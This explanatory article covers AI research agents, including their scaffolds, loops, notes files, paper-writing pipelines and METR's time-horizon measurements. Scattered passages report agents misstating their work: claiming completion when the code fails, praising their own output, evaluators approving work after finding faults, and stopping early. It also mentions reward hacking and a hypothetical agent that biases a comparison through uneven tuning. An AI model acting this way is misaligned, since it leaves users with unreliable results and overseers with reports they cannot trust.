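# AI agents that carry out research from a short brief, and the distance from first draft to finished result

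## What is a research agent, and when is its work finished?

A research agent is an AI system that takes a short written assignment, works on it at a computer for hours or days without step-by-step direction, and returns code, experiments or a written paper. The result usually looks complete, but it is harder to tell whether the person who asked for it can use it.

### The parts of an agent

A research agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Developers train the model on a large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They measure its error, or loss, on text held back from training. The loss is the average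 of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A drop of 0.005 nats means that the model gives the correct token about half a percent more probability on (geometric) average.

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a code runner or a browser, until it judges its task done or something stops it. The scaffold (some developers say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The brief is the short specification a person writes at the start.

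Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small example with three main files. A person writes the brief in the first, in plain language. The agent edits the second, which contains the code that trains a small language model. The third prepares the data and measures the error, and the agent may not change it. Each training run lasts five minutes. If the error falls, the agent keeps its change; otherwise it discards the change and tries another. It repeats this about a hundred times in a night. The measuring code is the verifier, meaning whatever judges whether the output is right or good enough. A verifier can be a program, a proof checker, another model or a person.

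Other scaffolds provide more files. The company Prime Intellect had agents work on a contest to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. It gave them separate files for the rules, the goal, the current plan and a lasting log.

A first draft is output that looks complete and runs, but that nobody has shown to meet the need behind the brief. A finished result is output that its intended user accepts and relies on without further work. The user, rather than the agent or its scaffold, therefore determines when the work is finished. Frederick Brooks described a similar idea in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He borrowed the writer Dorothy Sayers's division of creative work into the idea, the implementation and the interaction, with the work complete only when someone reads the book or runs the program.

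### Three standards of "done"

People who call a piece of computer work "done" may mean that it runs, that it passes a stated check, or that its user can rely on it. Each standard is stricter than the one before, and using one word for all three causes a lot of confusion.

A program can run for years with an undetected bug. In *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (1985), Jon Bentley tells of Vic Vyssotsky, a Bell Labs programmer who spent a week in the early 1960s making one routine of a compiler very fast, and broke it in the process. The bug surfaced two years later, because no program had called the routine in more than 100,000 compilations.

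Passing a check is better evidence, but only about what the check covers. Bentley gives the example of a sorting routine in which he typed the variable *n* where he needed *u*. The routine passed all his tests because the two happened to be equal in every one. He also quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

To meet the strictest standard, the user needs a reason to trust the result. Brooks separates what people need to use a program from what they need to believe it. For belief, he asks for three kinds of test cases: ordinary inputs, inputs at the limit of what the program allows, and inputs just beyond it, which the program should reject. A research report has no exact equivalent, but the closest is probably the raw logs, the code, and a fair account of what the experimenter tried and dropped.

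*Autoresearch* shows the gap between the last two standards. Its check is the error after five minutes of training on one machine. Karpathy points out that results from different hardware are not comparable, because a faster chip does more training in the same five minutes. A user may want a model that is better after a week of training on a different machine. After an overnight run, they have a list of promising changes that passed the check, but nobody yet knows which ones will also help in the week-long training.

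Agents that help produce research can also make it harder to judge. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reviews an eight-week contest to train the best very small language model. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, many of whom used coding agents. The agents made experiments easier to run and let more people take part, but also created new problems for the reviewers who had to score the entries and decide whose work they were.

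### The last ten percent

Programmers had a joke about this long before there were agents. In the version that Bentley printed and credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the remaining 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". The total is 180 percent because projects overrun, and they overrun at the end. Bentley printed it under the title "Rule of Credibility", which never caught on, according to *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang. The percentages are not measurements, and Bentley told readers to take this and the dozens of other slogans he printed with a grain of salt.

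Brooks had made a similar observation ten years earlier, drawing on his experience managing the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its large computers of the 1960s. It came out late and cost several times the estimate. He wrote that coding is "90 percent finished" for half of the total coding time, and that debugging is 99 percent complete most of the time. He recommended replacing percentages with milestones that leave no room for self-deception, such as a version that passes all its test cases.

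He also put a figure on the distance from a working program to a useful one. He starts from a debugged program that its own author can run on the machine where the author wrote it. Two separate conversions make it more valuable:

- To turn it into a product, which anybody can run, repair and extend, someone must generalize it, test it thoroughly and document it. Brooks estimates that a product costs at least three times as much as the bare program.
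- To turn it into a component of a larger system, someone must fit it to exact interfaces, hold it to a budget of memory and machine time, and test it together with the other components. That also costs at least three times as much as the program alone.

A product that is also part of a system needs both conversions, so Brooks multiplies the two threefold increases and estimates that it costs nine times as much as the working program. He calls the threefold figure for a product a rule of thumb. It is a practitioner's estimate, based on one very large project and what he had seen of others, and the multiplication assumes that neither conversion makes the other cheaper. If the ninefold estimate is right, the working program accounts for about 11 percent of the total cost, and the work people call "the last ten percent" accounts for almost all the rest.

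Brooks's ninefold figure does not apply directly to research agents. He starts from a debugged program, which is already better than many first drafts, so a draft may need more work than his figure suggests. But a report that one reader will use once needs no general-purpose design or interfaces, so much of the ninefold effort is unnecessary. How much work remains depends on who will rely on the result and for what purpose.

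### A brief for one night

Consider an invented brief:

> Find out whether showing a small language model shorter texts first lowers its final error. You have one GPU overnight and $100. Return a report.

A GPU is the kind of chip people use to train language models. Suppose a skilled person would need 16 hours for the job.

The literature does not settle the question. *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma* (2021) proposed starting models on short sequences, mainly to keep training stable. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says such early attempts made training steadier without clearly improving performance, and reports gains of up to 3.7 percent on common benchmarks from its own short-to-long method. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) describes the results on ordering training text as mixed. A "yes" and a "no" would therefore look equally plausible to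 the person who reads the report in the morning. Unlike *autoresearch*, the brief also gives the agent no score to lower. An agent that works harder to lower the short-first model's error than the other model's biases the comparison.

A brief that asks whether training on shorter texts first lowers a model's error can be read in several ways. The agent could sort whole documents by length. It could cut every text short early in training and allow longer pieces later, as *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma* did, or limit how far back the model can look and widen that window step by step, as Zhu and colleagues did. Only sorting changes the order in which the model sees the documents, and this can also change the order of subjects. Elgaar and Amiri sorted a fixed set of texts by linguistic scores such as word frequency. Sorting by frequency put more material from programming sites early and more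 general web text late. Sorting by length probably has a similar effect, since long texts cluster in certain kinds of source, such as books. An agent could therefore report that training on short texts first lowers the error when the real cause is that its model trained on forum posts first and books last, and the test text came from books. Keeping the mix of sources constant throughout training would separate the two explanations, but the brief does not ask for it.

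The amount of training data also has to match, or one model may do better simply because it was trained on more. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) describes a careful, small-scale design. It uses six groups of sentences, from three tokens long to eight, and mixes 5 percent of each earlier group into the later stages so that the model does not forget them. The sorted and unsorted versions each total 80,000 sentences.

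**How well should the comparison be tuned?** The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually shrink it towards the end of training. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on text in ascending order of quality. The sorted order clearly beat a shuffled one at a constant learning rate, but much of the advantage disappeared under the usual shrinking rate, because the best texts came when the steps were smallest. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which draws on more than 250 training runs, reports that changing the learning-rate schedule alone can reverse which of two data schedules gives the lower final loss.

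Neither study sorted text by length, but whatever text comes last gets the smallest training steps, so the same problem is likely here. An agent that keeps the standard settings, which people chose for shuffled text, may report that ordering has no effect. If it tries eight learning rates for the short-first model but only the default for the baseline (the existing method, here shuffled text), it may well report a success.

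The length of training matters in the same way. In the closest published test, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained a model of half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, shortest texts first. It performed about as well as their model trained on shuffled text, in 27.5 percent fewer steps. Most of the orderings they tried had an early lead that later narrowed. Their result does not quite answer the brief, because they used a fixed learning rate, the setting in which Luo and colleagues found that ordering looks best, and compared benchmark scores rather than loss. The agent could not repeat the test either. One run would take an Nvidia H100 chip roughly 21 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed, using the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The agent has to shrink the model, the data or both. If it shortens training too far,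 it will measure the "final" error when the short-first model is furthest ahead.

**How many repetitions?** Two training runs with identical settings end at slightly different errors because each starts from different random numbers, set by a "seed". Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, and researchers skimp on it too. Zhang and colleagues trained one model per ordering in that experiment, and Elgaar and Amiri ran three seeds only for their two smallest model sizes. Contest organizers have to be stricter. OpenAI's contest requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show that improvement at *p* < 0.01, according to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of answers for entrants. Roughly speaking, luck alone would produce such evidence less than one time in a hundred. Prime Intellect's contest also requires results to exceed a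 statistical noise floor, so that nobody wins by picking a lucky seed.

Suppose, to take an invented but reasonable number, that the final errors of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.004 nats. With *n* runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.004 × √(2/*n*). For a single pair of runs that is 0.0057 nats, more than the 0.005 improvement that the contest counts as a record. Reducing it to a third of 0.005 takes 12 runs of each kind, or 24 in all. In a ten-hour night, that allows 25 minutes per run and leaves no time for tuning. An experiment with far fewer runs is underpowered, meaning that it has too little data to detect the effect being tested. An agent that does one pair of runs might announce a gain that is pure luck, and one that does three pairs might find no significant difference and write "no effect" when the data are inconclusive.

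**What size of difference matters?** Taken literally, the brief counts any drop in error as a yes, even 0.0005 nats. Someone who has to re-sort all their training text to get that drop would probably not bother, while someone entering a contest might. The contest's threshold of 0.005 nats is a convention for records, and there is no special reason to use it elsewhere. An agent can choose a threshold before the first run and explain the choice in its report, or it can look at the difference first and then call it "meaningful" or "negligible". Both reports would contain the same table of results, but only the first would tell the reader what result would have counted as a no.

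## How does an agent keep working for days on a page of instructions?

The overnight brief about short texts is 25 words long. To carry it out, an agent has to look up earlier work, write training code, tune two models, run each about a dozen times and write a report. This can easily take several hundred actions. The agent's language model produces one reply at a time and retains nothing between replies, so the scaffold sends it a text, acts on the reply, adds the outcome to the text and sends it all again. Most of the engineering for long runs deals with the text getting too long or the model stopping too early.

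### The loop, step by step

```
read the brief and any notes from earlier sessions
write a plan
while time and money remain:
    send the model the brief, the plan and the record so far
    if the reply asks for a tool:
        run the tool and add its output to the record
        write results and failures to the notes
        if the record nearly fills the context window:
            replace the older part with a summary
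    else:                      # the reply is a final message
        if the verifier accepts the work: stop
        add "not finished, keep going" to the record
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the core of this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on which files the agent may change, the folder it is working in, and finally the user's request. The model replies with either a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or a message to the user. For a tool request, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user, which ends the turn.

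That basic loop does not verify the work. The run ends when the model stops calling tools, and its last message may describe the work as complete even if the code doesn't run. The person who sets up the run has to add the check at the bottom of the pseudocode.

The record also grows quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the 500th request is half a million tokens long, and all 500 requests together total about 125 million. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation through caching. If a request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, OpenAI's servers reuse the earlier work and process only what is new. An early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse. To keep the earlier text unchanged when a setting changes during a run, Codex adds a new message at the end instead of editing the old one.

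### What breaks on a long run

Over days of work, an agent fills its context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own reply. Codex handles the limit by compaction, which replaces the record of the conversation with a shorter version. At first, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the record passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that is supposed to preserve the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Users cannot read that item to check what it kept.

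Any summary leaves something out. In the short-texts job, it might record that the short-first model had the lower error but omit that the agent tried eight learning rates for that model and only one for the baseline. The final report would then contain an unfair comparison, and the agent would no longer have the information to notice it.

Agents usually keep notes in files so that they don't lose track of the work. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's Claude spent several days writing a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. One file held the brief, which stayed in the model's context and which the agent could revise. A second file served as a lab notebook, with the current status, accuracy at key points and known limitations. It also listed failed approaches and why they failed,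 so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them.

Good notes also let the scaffold discard the record entirely. In a 2026 engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that some models lose track of the task as the context window fills, and that some wrap up early as they approach what they take to be the limit, which it calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not eliminate this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scaffold cleared the window and started a new agent with a handoff file. A reset takes extra time and tokens, and the new agent won't have anything left out of the handoff file unless it can find it elsewhere.

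**The main agent can give parts of the work to subagents.** These are separate agents that each work in their own context window and return a short result. Working in parallel saves time, and using subagents keeps thousands of lines of intermediate output out of the main agent's record. For the short-texts brief, one subagent could search the literature while another wrote the code that measures document length.

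Whether to use one agent or several depends on how cleanly the work divides. Mishra-Sharma contrasts his cosmology program with a compiler that Claude wrote over roughly 2,000 sessions. Many agents could work on the compiler in parallel, but in the cosmology program a small early error shifts everything calculated after it, so he thinks a single agent working in order suits it better, with subagents where needed. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can call each other like tools, with a defined input and output, but have trouble working together as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy.

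**The agent stops before the work is done.** Mishra-Sharma calls this "agentic laziness" and gives the example of an agent that suggests continuing tomorrow because it is getting late. A common remedy is the "Ralph loop", a script that sends the agent back to work whenever it reports completion. Mishra-Sharma's sample command asks for 0.1 percent accuracy across the entire parameter range and allows up to 20 rounds. The loop ends early only if the agent writes "DONE".

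Since the agent writes that word itself, the loop works only if the agent has a proper test to run. Here it could compare its output with that of an established program called CLASS. For a while it tested only one set of parameters and missed bugs that appeared at others. After a few days the new program agreed with CLASS to better than 1 percent on its various outputs, but it was not accurate enough in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider it ready for production use.

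Where no reference program exists, a second agent can act as the verifier. Anthropic's engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of itself. The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions found real faults and then rationalized approving the work anyway. In one comparison, a single agent built a game-making program in which the game did not respond to the controls. A planner, a builder and an evaluator working together produced a version with a game the engineer could play, at more than 20 times the cost.

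Restarting an agent too often also causes problems. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialized agents that turns a hypothesis into a draft paper. Earlier versions often kept going after the main pieces were good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse through over-editing. The system now limits the number of rounds and is supposed to ask a person for direction when another round would add little, but its developers do not consider the problem solved.

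**A run can lose its work** if a machine crashes or the agent breaks something that worked an hour ago. To prevent this, Mishra-Sharma uses version control, software that stores successive versions of a project so that anyone can return to an earlier one. After every meaningful piece of work, the agent runs the tests and saves a new version, unless the code breaks a test that used to pass. The saved versions also let him follow progress from his phone.

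Version control usually covers code and small text files, but an experiment also depends on data, trained models and what the agent has learned so far. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a scaffold that saves all of these together, along with a record of the resources used, each time a run produces a result of a specified kind. The agent can later return to any saved state and take a different direction from there.

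### How much of this current models need

*Long-running Agents*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, argues that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with one short script and one data file. According to the essay, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor.

Developers also remove parts of their scaffolds as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and those assumptions become outdated. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic's engineer dropped the context resets and relied on compaction. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped making the agent build one feature at a time. He kept the planner, because the agent attempted less without it, and moved the evaluator to the end of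 the run. He found the evaluator worth its cost only on tasks the model could not do reliably alone.

His first attempt at simplifying removed too much at once. The results got worse, and he could not tell which part had mattered, so he switched to removing one component at a time. He drew his conclusions from building applications and reading the logs, so a research task might need different parts.

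In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced by dozens of agents using a system called Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that two months later a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. Early stopping still seems to be a problem, since Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section on what to do when a turn ends before the work is done.

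### Autoresearch: one file, one score

Karpathy's *autoresearch* needs very little of this machinery, because the agent keeps or discards each change based on a single score, measured after five minutes of training.

The score is validation bits per byte. Like the loss in nats per token, it is an average prediction error, but the average is per byte of text:

> bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

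Dividing the total loss by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and dividing that by the number of bytes makes models comparable when they split text into tokens differently. For example, one model might split 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.77 nats, while another splits the same text into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 3.47 nats. The second has a higher loss per token, but both have a total loss of about 693 nats, or 1 bit per byte. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte to store, so a model with that score could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size.

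Karpathy fixed the training time so that different kinds of change can be compared fairly. If the agent doubles the size of the model, each training step takes longer and the model gets fewer of them, so it has to learn more from each step to make up for it. The fixed time also makes the number of trials easy to estimate. Five-minute runs allow 12 an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night. But the five minutes don't include startup or the time the agent needs to choose and write each change. With two extra minutes per trial, the total drops to about 68.

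Actual counts vary. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, had an agent run 37 experiments overnight on his company's data, which produced a 19 percent improvement. Karpathy's best-known run covered 700 experiments in two days. Only 576 five-minute experiments fit into 48 hours back to back, so either the run took longer, or some experiments failed early or ran in parallel. The agent found 20 improvements, about 3 percent of what it tried.

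Such a loop tries each change only once, so it will keep some changes that scored well by luck. Suppose 100 changes in a row have no effect and the scores differ only by random noise. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the starting score, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 is about 4.2, so the agent would report around four improvements after a night in which none of the changes helped.

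The total gain is harder to attribute to chance. The best of 101 equally good runs should beat a typical one by about 2.5 standard deviations. That is less than 0.004 bits per byte, assuming four bytes per token and the invented noise of 0.004 nats per token used earlier. In one session from March 2026, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.970, roughly eight times as much. Karpathy's two-day run provides better evidence. When he applied all 20 changes to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster. The test does not show which of the changes were responsible, and the larger model was still fairly small.

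The design suits a small budget. It needs one GPU, and a bad idea wastes only five minutes. The agent can work with almost no memory of earlier steps, because the best version of the file and the list of past scores contain most of what it needs to continue. No second model has to judge the work, and in the morning a person can review the changes to one file of moderate length. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, since his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

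The loop's simplicity also limits what it can find. The loop discards changes that help only in combination, unless the agent tries them together, and changes that help only after an hour of training. Abdelmoneum and colleagues name three conditions that *autoresearch* relies on: a bounded set of things to change, a short run, and an automatic score. The short-texts brief only partly meets the short-run condition, and it has no automatic score.

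### Pipelines that write a whole paper

Without a score to follow, a scaffold needs another way to decide what comes next. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic collaborators, uses a fixed sequence of four phases, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The system first proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then runs experiments and takes notes, writes a paper from the notes and plots, and passes the paper to an automated reviewer.

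The original version started from working code that a person supplied, and carried out up to five experiments in order. That often led to short-sighted experimentation, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), which introduced a version that writes its own starting code and explores several lines of work at once. Lu and colleagues divide its experiments into four stages, each with a rule for when to stop:

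1. Build a basic prototype, until it runs.
2. Tune its settings, until training settles down and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main experiments, until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
4. Remove parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter, again until the budget runs out.

Within each stage the system builds a tree of experiments. Each node holds one experiment's plan, code, results, plots and any error message, and each experiment can run for at most an hour. At each step the system picks several nodes and runs a new version of each in parallel. Sometimes it picks a failed node and tries to repair it. Otherwise a language model chooses promising nodes based on their results, training curves and plots. At the end of the stage, a model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. The tree keeps weaker branches so the system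 can return to them, whereas *Autoresearch* follows one path and drops whatever fails.

Other nodes in the tree rerun an experiment with different seeds and combine the results into an average and a standard deviation, which the short-texts brief would need. A complete paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. The stopping rules concern working code, stable training and spent budgets, but don't require that the experiments answer the question. The output is a first draft, though one of three papers the team submitted to a workshop scored above its acceptance threshold.

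*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AiScientist, another system with almost the same name but a different design. Its stages have no fixed order. A coordinating agent calls on specialists that read papers, set priorities, write code or run experiments, and it can send the work back to an earlier step when a result undermines an assumption. The coordinating agent sees only short summaries and an index of the project's files. The specialists read the files in full and write their findings back.

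The scaffold has different rules for different kinds of file. Agents can add to logs of experiments and failures but never overwrite them. Plans and analyses have a current version, and older versions remain available. Short-lived control information can change freely. If the eight learning rates in the short-texts example had been logged, they would stay in the log however often the agents' own records were summarized.

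Chen and colleagues gave each task one GPU and 24 hours. In one run, on a contest to detect insulting comments, the system completed 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours without human help, and 18 of them improved on the best result so far. To measure what the shared files contribute, they removed them and ran the tests again:

| Test | With shared files | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing published papers (PaperBench), average score | 33.7 | 27.3 |
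| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench Lite), share of tasks earning a medal | 82% | 50% |

Without the files, the system still produced valid contest entries about as often, but it lost the later improvements, as one would expect if agents were repeating work or forgetting why something had failed. The contest result is the stronger evidence, because the gap is large and a program computes the scores. On PaperBench, the gap is smaller, a language model does the grading, and a full evaluation costs about $832, which limits how often anyone can repeat it.

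Chen and colleagues also found that the full system spent more of its steps on checking and fewer on experiments in the PaperBench tasks where it scored well than in those where it scored badly. They suggest that the high-scoring runs reached a useful version early and then had time to verify it. Easier papers could produce the same pattern, since a system that gets its code working sooner has more of the 24 hours left for checking.

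## How long a task can agents complete, and how reliably?

Chen and colleagues let their system run for up to 24 hours on each task, but running time is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers.

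Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, but someone who wants to hand over a three-day job still needs to know how often agents fail on shorter jobs and whether their job resembles METR's tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster on a GPU, takes eight hours.

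METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task length is four hours rather than five. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

An agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People review suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the task asks. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

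> ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A larger *a* means a more capable agent, and a larger *b* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. For example, with invented values of *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.6, and time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 32 minutes and the 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes.

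A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up less and often write code in one go.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in its January update and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 110 days (3.6 months).

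Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months between the two reports. This roughly agrees with the faster estimates, but it is only a rough check because METR used new, harder tasks for the latest figure. The choice of tasks matters a good deal. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its task suite and testing software in January.

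METR needed the harder tasks because models could already complete nearly all of the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours on the old task suite are unreliable.

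The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate, and the available data cannot rule this out.

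Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a small improvement could carry a model across that whole range. Outside it, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. They do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

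### What a 50% figure hides

Few people would hand over a job if half the results were going to be wrong, unless they could cheaply tell which half. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate success at other lengths. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing fatally in each minute of human work that the task contains. It then has to survive every minute, and the chances multiply. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon *h*:

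> chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on one job succeeds 64% of the time on a job twice as long. With *h* at 27 hours, the agent reaches 80% on tasks of up to 8.7 hours, 90% on tasks up to 4.1 hours, and 99% only on tasks up to 23.5 minutes. On a 16-hour job with a checkable answer, it would succeed about 66% of the time. The overnight brief about short texts is that long but has no checkable answer, so this estimate doesn't directly apply to it.

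Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons double at almost the same rate as 50% horizons. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and Ord's formula holds, the 80% horizon will reach 27 hours about six months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon will reach it about 22 months after.

The formula can be checked against the 80% horizons that METR has published for older models. Ord used the original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes the figures METR reported that month. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) repeats METR's two figures for GPT-5, which were published before the correction.

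| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, Ord's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 18 min |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min |

Ord's formula predicts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results well, especially after the correction, but GPT-5's poorly. On METR's curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 72% of 44-minute tasks, where the formula predicts 80%. But METR's 80% horizons are also imperfect measurements. In a January note for METR (2026), a co-author of the original paper explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon.

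### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis that lets the failure rate rise or fall over a task. The analysis replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and a *k* below 1 means that failures become rarer as the task goes on. The estimated *k* was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

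With a lower *k*, agents do worse on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon than the constant-rate formula predicts, and better on longer ones. The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's logistic curve and sets the 80% horizon at one-fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

| | Constant rate | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) | Logistic curve |
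|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Longest task at 90% success | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Success on a 108-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

All three are extrapolations from older models. They differ by about a factor of two at 80%, which a cautious user could tolerate, and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Such curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a constant-rate curve and a logistic one to results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and both ranked the models in much the same order. METR's co-author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabeled.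 METR's whole suite had 228 tasks. So nobody knows how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability, and Ord himself calls such horizons deeply uncertain.

If agents notice and repair their mistakes, that could explain a falling failure rate. Ord's original formula doesn't allow for such repairs, because it assumes that any failed step makes the whole task fail. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that answered without reasoning first, while the model Qwen3, which reasoned before answering, stayed relatively stable through 100 turns. Asking a model to reconsider can also lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

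The failure rate may seem to fall with task length only because some tasks are harder per hour than others, an explanation Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten. The agent succeeds on about 72% of one-hour tasks. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would succeed on about 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

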